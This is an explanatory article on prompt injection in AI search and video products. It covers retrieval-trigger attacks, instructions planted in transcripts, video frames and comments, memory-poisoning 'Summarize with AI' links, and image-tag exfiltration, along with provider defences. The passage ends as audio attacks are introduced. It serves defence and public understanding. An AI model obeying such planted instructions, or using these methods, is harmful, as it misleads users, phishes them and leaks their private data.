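# Prompt Injection in AI Search and Video Products, and How Providers Defend Against It

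## What is prompt injection, and why are AI search and video assistants exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next. The attacker places an instruction in material that the model should only read, such as a web page, a video transcript or a viewer's comment, and the model follows it. AI search products and video assistants are exposed every time someone uses them because they mainly process text written by strangers. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, condense pages that Google did not write and that the user has usually never opened. Video assistants do much the same with speech, captions and comments.

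In May 2026 Google's search page showed a closely related weakness with no attacker involved. People who searched for the single word "disregard", expecting a definition, got an acknowledgement. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) recorded the AI Overview as "Understood. Message disregarded", above blank space that pushed the dictionary entry down the page. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported a different reply, which promised to ignore the previous prompt and start fresh, and found the same problem with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget". Adding the word "definition" did not seem to help. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* reported that the usual definition snippet had vanished for those three words. On 22 May Google said that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting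 some action-related queries" and promised a fix. It told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the new search features announced that week.

This was not strictly prompt injection, because nobody planted any text and the person typing is entitled to give the system commands. But a search box is supposed to treat whatever is typed into it as the thing to look up, and that failed when the search term was also a command. Google's statement did not explain the technical cause, so the link to prompt injection is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If a model can mistake a dictionary query for a command, it can make the same mistake with a sentence on a web page.

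### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user gives the model the hostile instruction. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in content that the model later reads for someone else. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) makes the same distinction and lists emails, documents and calendar invites as typical places where these instructions are hidden.

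The two forms of prompt injection harm different people. In an early direct case, users embarrassed a recruitment startup by manipulating a Twitter bot it had released in September 2022. The bot ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, and replied automatically to anyone who mentioned remote work. Users wrote tweets that made it reveal its own instructions, and one got it to talk of overthrowing the president. The indirect form harms the user. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), identified only as David C, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter asked for an honest score and doesn't know that the candidate has also given the model an instruction.

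Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained about. A jailbreak is an attempt by users to defeat a model's own safety rules, for instance to get instructions for making a weapon. Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters in practice because safety training against dangerous requests may not stop prompt injection. A planted sentence that makes a search assistant recommend one hotel over another is not a dangerous request, so even a model with excellent training of this kind may not refuse it.

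Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. The US standards body NIST (2025) classes both jailbreaking and direct prompt injection as "direct prompting attacks", and describes attackers who inject a jailbreak to override a developer's instructions. An attacker can also plant a jailbreak in a web page, which makes the same text both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

### One sequence of text

The exposure comes from how an application passes input to its model. Each time a user asks something, the provider's software assembles a context, which is everything the model receives at once. *Explaining prompt injection* (Luis Rijo, 2026), written for the advertising trade site PPC Land, lists the usual parts: the developer's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools the model can use, and whatever those tools return, which in a search product is web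 pages. The software converts all of this into one long sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that a model works with. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the end, and repeats.

Providers use special markers, called role tags, to show where the system's instructions end and where a user's message or a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and no separate mechanism checks them and blocks an instruction that came from the wrong place. The model has learned to respect the tags, but it can fail to do so.

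In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure of how well models separate instructions from data, and built a dataset to estimate it. None of the models they tested achieved high separation. Rewording the prompt or training the model further either did little to improve separation or made the model less useful. Those models are now old, so the result is best treated as historical.

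Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran a conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct tags, passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability. The figure was 83% with the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The role assigned to these passages therefore depended on their style, and the tags made almost no difference.

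Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering) send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but a second experiment supports a causal link. When the team rephrased planted text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

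Models do not follow every order they read. In the same paper, when the researchers hid a plain fake user command in a web page and ran 100 attacks, most of the models followed the command in 0 to 2% of them, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but do not reliably track where text came from. If so, low failure rates against known attacks are weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

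### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless website might build a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed in the name field into the middle of a command. A malicious visitor could then type text that ended the intended command and began another, such as one to delete a table. Nothing in the query showed that the second command came from the visitor.

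Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw the same pattern in language models. The data scientist Riley Goodside had just shown that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would instead follow an instruction inside it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, and it came into common use. According to Rijo, the company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 as "command injection", and Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining "prompt injection" on 13 May.

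SQL injection has a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap for the visitor's name and passes the name separately. The database then never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language-model equivalent, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with two such inputs, and that injections in the data input still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the idea was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

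*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the NCSC's technical director, David C, gives the fullest explanation of why. A database treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, and a parameterised query keeps them apart. The paper argues that a language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. On this account, training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking which parts are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. AI search and video products also have to interpret the content they receive. A database can store a name without interpreting it, but a model that summarises a web page has to process the page's meaning, and it processes any instructions on the page in the same way.

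NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection because both let an attacker send commands through a channel meant for data. David C accepts the resemblance but objects that developers who think of prompt injection as another SQL injection will expect the same kind of fix. The NCSC post instead compares it to a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to reduce both their likelihood and their impact. Whether the flaw can ever be completely fixed is still an open question, but his advice applies to products on sale now.

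### How a stranger's text reaches the model

Until early 2023, discussion of prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the indirect form, in which the attacker puts instructions in content that the assistant reads. They showed it working on Bing Chat, the search assistant that Microsoft had recently launched on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in the Edge browser. The team hid instructions in the comments of web pages stored on their own machine, so they could test the attack without putting anything on the public web. The assistant followed the instructions, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Jailbreak prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when they were placed in a page.

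The paper consists of worked demonstrations and reports no success rates, so it shows that the attack was possible but provides little evidence of how reliably it worked. Its description of the route is still useful. An attacker needs no account with the AI provider and no access to the model, only what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to change something that the model will read at run time.

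Suppose someone asks an AI search product which of two electric bicycles has the better battery. Products differ in their details, which providers rarely publish in full, but a query goes roughly like this:

1. The provider's standing instructions enter the context. No stranger has touched them.
2. The user's question follows. It is normally safe, unless the user has pasted in text copied from a website. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which an attacker's site slipped a prompt into whatever a visitor copied.
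3. The model turns the question into one or more search queries. On the first round, these depend only on the user's words.
4. Retrieval, the step that finds relevant material, adds text from several web pages. **This is the main point of entry.** A shop or reviewer controls every word of its own page, including words that a human visitor cannot see. On a forum or a page of customer reviews, any member of the public can add some. An attacker can also use ordinary search-engine optimisation to make a page more likely to turn up.
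5. The model writes an answer with links to its sources. If it decides to search again first, the new queries may reflect something it read in step 4, and they bring in more pages.
6. The user asks a follow-up question. The earlier material may still be in the context, and any planted instruction with it.

The range of strangers in step 4 is growing. In May 2026, MacRumors reported that Google was adding previews of opinions from Reddit, other forums and social media to its AI search results. These opinions can help someone choose a bicycle, for example, but they also mean that a stranger may be able to get text in front of the model by writing a post, without owning a website.

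With a video assistant, the first steps are the same. A viewer opens an hour-long interview and asks for a summary and for what other viewers thought of it. The software puts the provider's instructions and the viewer's request into the context, then loads material about the video. Depending on the product, this material can include all of the following.

| Material | Who can put words in it | What the viewer is likely to notice |
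|---|---|---|
| Title and description | The uploader | The title, and perhaps the first lines of the description |
| Captions or transcript | The uploader, or anyone whose speech is in the recording | Little, if the viewer asked for a summary in order to skip the video |
| Images from the video | The uploader, or whoever made a sign or screen that appears in shot | Text that stays on screen long enough to read |
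| Comments | Anyone allowed to post under the video | The few comments at the top |

The table includes images because some models read text in pictures, and Greshake and colleagues had already built an example of a prompt hidden in an image. Comments are unusual because a viewer may have good reason to trust the channel, but that trust does not extend to the thousands of people who comment under its videos. Their comments enter the model's context when the viewer asks for other viewers' opinions.

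### What an injected instruction can do

The harm from an injection depends mostly on what the product can do after reading the text. The mildest harm is a distorted answer. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results and politically slanted answers, and warned that the same method could hide particular sources or insert undisclosed advertising. Rijo describes StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark with 3,168 attack trials on two web agents doing shopping tasks. Indirect injection succeeded in roughly 42 to 68% of trials. In some cases the shopper still got an acceptable recommendation, and so would have had little reason to suspect that a rival seller had lost out.

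A phishing message that appears to come from the provider is worse, because it harms the user directly. In one demonstration, Bing Chat told the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and needed to verify their account to claim it. The planted text set only the goal, and the assistant came up with the persuasive wording itself, including a warning that the offer was valid "only for a limited time". People have learned to be somewhat suspicious of emails like this, but they have had much less practice doubting a search engine.

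Prompt injection can also be used for exfiltration, which means sending a user's private information to an outside party. Attackers usually put the information inside a web address, so that opening a link or loading an image delivers it. Greshake and colleagues designed an attack that persuaded users to give their real names and then sent the names out this way. They envisioned a government using it to identify journalists or whistleblowers. The more an assistant can access, the more it can leak. One connected to the user's mailbox could expose years of correspondence, rather than just the current conversation.

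The most serious harm is an unwanted action, such as sending a message, changing a file or buying something. In a mock-up with an email account and an address book, the same team made an assistant forward the planted instruction to the user's contacts, where it could take over other assistants. A search assistant can take such actions only if it does more than write text, for example if it also fills in forms or operates a logged-in browser.

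Companies that build such agents rank the dangers similarly. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in October 2025 that attackers' aims ranged from biasing an agent's opinion while shopping to making it fetch and leak private data. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his remarks along with Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: reading untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. Search and video assistants have the first property by design, so the stakes depend on how many of the others a provider adds.

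Willison liked the rule but pointed out that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. Meta changed the label on its two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

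The ranking describes harm to one person on one occasion. A slanted answer harms its reader far less than a stolen password would, but a popular search product could give the same slanted answer to a great many people, few of whom would have reason to check it.

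## How do web pages steer AI search answers?

A planted page can change an AI search answer only if the search system retrieves it from among the pages that might answer the question, and the model then follows an instruction on it or treats a claim on it as true. Many tests of prompt injection skip retrieval by putting the hostile text straight into the model's context, so they don't show how an outsider's page would be retrieved.

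### Getting retrieved

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured the first hurdle separately, in systems that retrieve by embedding. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system embeds the user's query, compares it with the embedding of every stored document, and passes the closest few documents to the language model. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

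This puts an injected instruction at a disadvantage. A command to give a fixed answer has little in common with a question about opening a bank account, so their embeddings lie far apart. The researchers planted such a command in 11 public document collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million items each and ran 100 ordinary queries against each. On its own, the command never reached the top five results.

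Their attack divides the planted text into two parts. The "attack fragment" carries the instruction. The "trigger fragment" is a short string, usually ten tokens long, that serves only to make the whole text more similar to one chosen query. If q is the query, a the attack fragment and E the embedding model, the attacker wants the trigger t that maximizes the similarity between E(q) and E(t + a). To find it, the method repeatedly scores a large batch of candidate strings and draws the next batch from a pool weighted towards the best of them. The attacker needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, without seeing its internals or knowing what else is in the collection. One trigger cost about $0.21 at OpenAI's prices.

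Planted text with a three-token trigger reached the top five for 28% of queries on average. Five tokens raised that to 63% and ten tokens to 94%. The best earlier method for an attacker without inside access was to copy the user's question into the planted text. It did worse, and on one collection of debating arguments it got the text retrieved only about 20% of the time.

The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but how closely the genuine documents matched the query did. On MS MARCO, the largest collection, ten tokens were enough for the attack to succeed on 74% of queries. The fifth-best genuine document there had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A question that many good pages already answer is therefore harder to attack than one that hardly anyone has written about.

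The team also tested eight embedding models on a collection of financial questions, from small open models to the commercial services of OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. The attack achieved near-perfect retrieval on all of them when the attacker knew which model the system used. Triggers built for a small Qwen model from Alibaba worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Triggers built for OpenAI's model worked on other models 74% of the time on average.

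Chang and colleagues then tested three defences that work at the retrieval stage:

- **Paraphrasing** rewords the user's query before the search, in the hope that a trigger built for one wording will miss another. On most collections this cut retrieval by less than ten percentage points, though on a set of COVID-19 research papers it brought the rate down to about 44%. When the attacker built the trigger against several paraphrases at once, the attack recovered, even on paraphrases it had not seen.
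- **Perplexity filtering** looks for text that a language model finds improbable, which an optimised string of tokens usually is. The planted texts scored 154 on average and clean documents 47, so the filter looked promising. Then the researchers simply repeated the planted text within the same document, and its score fell to 14. A filter that also flagged unusually low scores might catch that version, but they did not report testing one.
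- **Token masking** blanks out some of the words in a document. Masking ten at random had no effect. Masking exactly the trigger's tokens did help, but a defender has no easy way to find them, since they can sit anywhere in the text and many are common words such as "business".

The 94% figure comes from experiments on systems that retrieve by embedding alone, not on any live product, so it does not measure the chance of getting a planted page into Google's AI Overviews. Many search systems also use keyword matching or have a second model reorder the results, and the paper acknowledges that either could weaken the attack. A web search engine also has evidence from outside a page's text, such as which other sites link to it.

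In one respect, though, live AI search may be easier to attack than a test collection, because one question can trigger several related searches, a practice known as "fan-out". Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found that about 76% of the pages cited in AI Overviews in July 2025 came from the ordinary results for the user's own query. In a later study the share was about 38%, and Ahrefs attributes the drop to greater use of fan-out results. If that is right, an attacker can target any of several searches that the user never sees, and some will be narrow enough that the attacker has few good pages to outrank.

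### Obeying a page and believing it

Even when a search system retrieves a planted instruction, the model may not follow it. Chang and colleagues gave the retrieved documents to 11 open models, and the planted command to answer "Yes" to everything succeeded on nearly every model and collection, often for close to 100% of queries. When OpenAI's GPT-4o worked as an email agent, the system retrieved the planted email for every question, but GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in at most 16% of trials.

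GPT-4o followed planted instructions much more often when they looked like part of its task. One planted email presented a survey as the only way to answer the user's question, and the agent sent the survey's phishing link to the user's contacts in up to 99% of trials. In 2 to 4% of trials, GPT-4o working alone ran a planted program that stole login keys, but the rate reached 80% when it worked in a team of agents. The researchers suspect that the agent running the code trusted the request because it came from another agent, and never saw the original email. These models are old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current products.

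A page can also steer an answer through false content, without any instruction. An injected instruction is meant to change the model's task, whereas with false content the model still tries to answer the user's question but relies on a page that is wrong.

False content has an advantage at the retrieval stage because it is about the same subject as the user's question. Chang and colleagues also tested documents that supported a wrong answer to a particular question. Without a trigger, these documents reached the top five results for between 46% and 100% of questions, depending on the collection. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, then gave the planted wrong answer to between 31% and 66% of the questions, compared with 3% to 7% when nobody had planted anything. The test used a different embedding model from the main experiments, so the comparison with the command that never surfaced is inexact,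 but the gap is large.

### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested false content on live AI products after Lily Ray, a search consultant, told him that businesses were manipulating AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He described the test in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. In it, he claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters, cited a South Dakota contest that never happened, and ranked himself first. He filled the other places with real reporters who had given permission and with invented ones.

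Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini assistant did too. Germain also wrote a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the subject during the recording, the AI Overview described two of these officers and their achievements.

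Germain had picked a subject with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reported that Google's search data for the subject was a flat line. That fits what Chang and colleagues found about weak competition, although Germain used no optimised trigger. None was needed, because a page whose title nearly matches the query is already close to it.

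Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title by publishing an article that ranked Notopoulos first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI product asked about it still named Germain. By then the BBC had published Germain's account of the experiment and several blogs had picked it up, and Germain thinks this extra coverage made the difference. The BBC's article said the claim was false. If Germain is right, the debunking helped keep the claim in circulation by putting the same names and the same contest on a much better-known website.

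The experiment used a couple of pages on silly subjects, so it gives no success rate and may exaggerate how easy it is to plant a claim about something people actually search for. But Germain also found examples on subjects where companies had more to gain. AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study that a company had put online, and answers to financial questions drew on sponsored content.

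People manipulated search results long before AI search existed. Ticong reports that, in the BBC's follow-up, Ray argued that the format of AI answers makes manipulation more serious, because a list of ten links encouraged people to compare sources and a single AI answer does not. Someone who reads on Germain's website that Germain is the world's best at something can see who wrote it. An AI answer may include a link, but Germain said that people click these links much less than they used to click search results.

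### Does false content count as prompt injection?

The hot-dog article was not prompt injection under the definition used here because, as Germain describes it, it contained no instructions for a model. The AI products handled the page as data, as they should, but mistakenly treated it as reliable.

OpenAI's definition also requires malicious instructions, so it leads to the same conclusion, but an example in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes the boundary less clear. In that example, an email contains "misinformation that tricks the model" into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The email may work through false statements, but it leads to an action the user never requested. A practical test is whether the text made the model do something outside the user's task. Germain's article did not, since a person who asked Google for the best hot-dog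 eater among technology reporters got an answer to that question, though a false one.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different defences. A classifier for injected instructions detects features such as a command, a sentence addressed to an AI system or an attempt to override earlier orders. The hot-dog article had none of these. It read like any other ranking, and a classifier strict enough to flag its wording would also flag many honest "best of" articles. Flagging it for the right reason would require knowing that there was no contest in South Dakota. Nothing in the article indicated this, and another page was unlikely to contradict it on such an obscure subject.

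More elaborate prompt injections are similarly hard to detect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Filters that classify incoming text as hostile or clean usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In one example from 2025, an email to a ChatGPT user that read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring worked in 50% of tests.

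Better separation of instructions from data would not have stopped Germain either, because a model that ignored every instruction in web pages could still have repeated the hot-dog ranking. Checking who published the claim and whether any independent source supported it might have helped, as might telling the user that the whole answer came from one reporter's personal website.

### Links that bring their own prompt

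Some businesses get the user to deliver the instruction instead of relying on retrieval. Websites have begun to offer "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open ChatGPT, Copilot or another assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt is part of the link's web address, so the website's operator chooses the wording. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these prompts also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

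The attack depends on memory, a feature that lets an assistant keep facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. An assistant that saves the request may treat it as the user's own preference from then on. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the blog, and the finance chief, who has forgotten the button, signs a contract worth millions.

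Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to add a full paragraph of marketing copy to the assistant's memory. A free software package called CiteMET supplies ready-made code for the buttons, and some website plugins do the same, so a marketing department can use the technique without knowing much about how it works.

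Microsoft's post is good evidence that companies are trying this, but weak evidence that it works on current products. The figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the request. It notes that results varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

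The technique falls between direct and indirect prompt injection, because a third party writes the instruction but the assistant receives it as the user's own message. This weakens one of the protections Microsoft lists for Copilot, which is to keep the user's instructions separate from outside content.

Filtering is more likely to work here than against the hot-dog article, because these prompts contain an instruction. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants with prompts that include words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". Honest users also ask assistants to remember things, so a filter that relied on those words alone would produce false positives. Users can also check their assistant's saved memories and delete anything they don't recognise, although this only helps people who know to check.

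Microsoft raises another risk for websites with comments or forums. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers post there. A company that only wanted to promote itself could therefore lead the assistant to give extra weight to an instruction injected in the company's own comment section.

### Google's reply

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026 Google rewrote the opening of its spam policies, the rules websites must follow to appear in its search results. The earlier version defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "in order to rank highly". The current version covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, and gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. Trying to manipulate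 an AI answer now counts as spam even if the page isn't meant to rank highly.

Google presented this as a clarification. PPC Land (2026) also reported that the update added no new rules and only applied existing ones to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The penalties are also unchanged. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers, and it can rank a site lower or remove it from the results. If a site keeps trying to evade the rules, Google may remove more of its pages and exclude it from features such as Top Stories.

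Several of the older rules are useful against prompt injection. The policy bans text that a site hides from human visitors to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background or text with a font size of zero. An attacker might hide an injected instruction on a web page the same way. The policy also bans showing a search engine different content from what visitors see. Another rule covers spam that users post in comments and forums. According to the policy, site owners often don't know it is there.

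Penalties of this kind have an advantage over a filter for instructions because they work at the retrieval stage. If Google drops a page from its results, the page can't reach the model through Google Search, whether it contains a command or a lie. But Google has to identify the page first. Germain's article was in AI answers within a day, and recognising it as false required outside knowledge that a classifier would have lacked. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why the policy is difficult to enforce at the source.

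The policy also covers only Google Search, so it doesn't protect someone who asks ChatGPT the same question, and it doesn't seem to cover a button that writes to another company's assistant. It doesn't mention the most common version of Germain's trick, the "best of" list in which a company ranks itself first, although Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects.

Google seems to have changed how it handles those lists. Ray collected AI Overviews for 100 searches for the best business product in some category, on three dates between April and June 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that AI Overviews became 38% less likely to cite pages on which a company ranked itself first. When Google's AI answers did cite such a page, they left the company out of the recommendation 83% of the time. Search Engine Journal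 reports a figure of 69% across AI Overviews and AI Mode. The recommendations went to established market leaders instead. Ray points out in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that a company's list may now count in favor of the competitors it names.

If Ray is right, Google has found a way to partly counter false content without fact-checking, by using a page but discounting its author's claims about itself. The evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small and limited to business products, and established companies might have won those recommendations anyway because many other pages praise them. Ray also has a commercial interest, as Rijo notes, because consultancies like Ray's sell help to companies that Google has penalised. Growth Memo, a search-marketing newsletter, cited data from the analytics firm Peec that showed no drop in citations of self-promoting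 lists across ChatGPT, Google's AI products, Perplexity and Copilot. That article covered the aftermath of a mid-January Google update, so the two findings may describe different periods.

Rijo counted four Google spam updates in 2026 by early October. That month, when asked about using such lists to do well in AI search, John Mueller of Google replied that its systems would eventually catch up, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*. The word "eventually" suggests that the lists still worked in some cases. In November, Google used its marketing account to tell companies' heads of marketing to stop publishing "Top 10" lists, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*.

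People who study these tactics expect them to change. Ray describes a cycle in which marketers discover a trick, the trick spreads, and search companies build something to stop it. BuzzStream's *AI Search Tactics That Will Bite You Later with Lily Ray* includes paid media mentions, where a company pays someone else to praise it, among the next candidates for a crackdown. Growth Memo doubts that Google can detect payments for a place on a supposedly objective list, because the deals are private. Such a list doesn't need to contain instructions to a model, and discounting what a company says about itself would not help, because the praise appears under someone else's name.

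## How can a video, its transcript or its comments carry instructions?

Any part of a video that reaches a model can carry an instruction, and so can its comments. Some of these channels are obvious to a viewer, while others are almost invisible.

### Titles and descriptions

A video's title is a poor place to hide an instruction, because viewers are more likely to read it than anything else, but it matters more for retrieval. Search Engine Land reported in July 2026 that YouTube advises creators to use clear chapters and descriptive titles, because these help its systems match parts of a video to viewers' questions. An uploader could therefore use an ordinary title to get the video retrieved and put the instruction elsewhere, much as Chang and colleagues did with their two-part planted texts.

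A description has more room and gets less attention. At least one early tool, a third-party plugin called VoxScript that let ChatGPT summarise YouTube videos in 2023, passed descriptions to the model along with transcripts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. But the best-known demonstrations have used other channels, so the risk from descriptions is mostly inferred from how the tools work.

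### Transcripts

An uploader can edit a video's transcript without changing the video. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger added an instruction to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos and asked ChatGPT, through VoxScript, to summarise it. VoxScript passed the instruction to the model along with the rest of the transcript. As he reported in Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, ChatGPT said that the injection had succeeded, took on the persona of a genie and told jokes. Nobody in the video mentions the instruction, so a person watching it wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. Rehberger also tried Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the injection failed only because Bard couldn't load the transcript and made up the contents instead.

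It was the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin that Willison had seen in the wild, but it wasn't very reliable. When Avram Piltch, the editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware, repeated it, it worked in about 20% of attempts. Even then, ChatGPT usually added a joke and left out the genie. Piltch also planted other instructions in the transcripts of some of the site's own videos. Instructions to tell a joke or finish with Rick Astley lyrics sometimes worked, but instructions to print particular words, use emojis or abandon the summary did not. A second plugin, Video Insights, never followed the planted text. Piltch suspected that it had better security but couldn't confirm this. These were informal tests of a now very old model, so the 20% figure is of little use for judging current products.

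Transcripts can also carry false content. In May 2026, Dutchcowboys, a Dutch technology site, reported on a test by Stanley Leijnse, a search-marketing specialist. Leijnse invented a hobby called "hydro-acoustic stamp washing" and attributed it to a real person, Gijs Bodenstaff. He used AI tools to make two YouTube Shorts (short vertical videos) that presented it as an ordinary pastime. Making them took less than a minute, with a tool that costs €40 a year. He uploaded a timestamped transcript with each video, and the transcripts included invented details such as ultrasonic baths and a theory that every stamp has its own "sound fingerprint".

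Within an hour of publication, Gemini was presenting the hobby as real, including the ultrasonic baths. Two to three days later, it had dropped the false claims and was describing the hobby as a search-marketing and AI experiment. According to Leijnse, Gemini accepts a new claim when nothing contradicts it, then looks for independent confirmation and corrects itself if it finds none. That may be right, but a lack of confirmation wouldn't by itself show that the hobby was an experiment. It seems more likely that Gemini found a page describing the test. If so, publicity led to the correction here, whereas Germain believed it had helped the hot-dog ranking persist.

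The test also can't show that the uploaded transcripts caused the outcome, because the videos themselves described the hobby and Leijnse didn't publish a comparison video without a transcript. Still, it extends Germain's result from web pages to video, on a subject with even less competition.

### Text on screen

An attacker can also put an instruction in the frames of a video. Rehberger demonstrated this in August 2024 on Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models, though the main example in Embrace the Red's *Google AI Studio* used documents. A user uploaded a set of employee performance reviews, and one employee had hidden an instruction in their own file. Gemini followed it and wrote an image tag for each review. An image tag is code that makes a browser fetch a picture from a web address, and each address contained a summary of one person's review. The browser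 fetched the pictures automatically, which sent the summaries to Rehberger's server. He could make each picture a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing.

In a second demonstration, Rehberger triggered the same leak with text inside the frames of a video. The attack required Gemini to obey text that it should only have read, and the AI Studio website to then load images from an address the attacker chose. Google fixed the second failure. Its security team had given Rehberger no timetable, so he tagged Logan Kilpatrick of Google in a public post on X, and within 24 hours AI Studio was displaying image tags as plain text. This stopped data from leaking through images, but it did not stop Gemini from obeying text in a video.

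Viewers are more likely to notice text like this the longer it stays on screen, but a model can detect it only in the frames it receives, and many video models receive only a small sample. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a two-minute video with 3,600 frames, of which the model receives 16, or about one every eight seconds. The paper points out that a four-second clip can fall entirely between two sampled frames, even though any human viewer would see it.

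Sparse sampling makes it harder for an attacker to inject instructions through text that appears only briefly. Gemini samples one frame per second by default. At that rate, text that stays on screen for a full second will normally appear in a sampled frame, while text shown for a thirtieth of a second has about a 3% chance if its timing is random. An attacker who isn't worried about viewers noticing can leave the text up for longer, which may be a reasonable bet if the target asked for a summary to avoid watching the video.

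### Sound

In the simplest audio attack, someone in the recording says the instruction aloud. Listeners would hear it but might take it for a joke or an odd aside. Researchers have found ways to make a spoken instruction much harder to notice.

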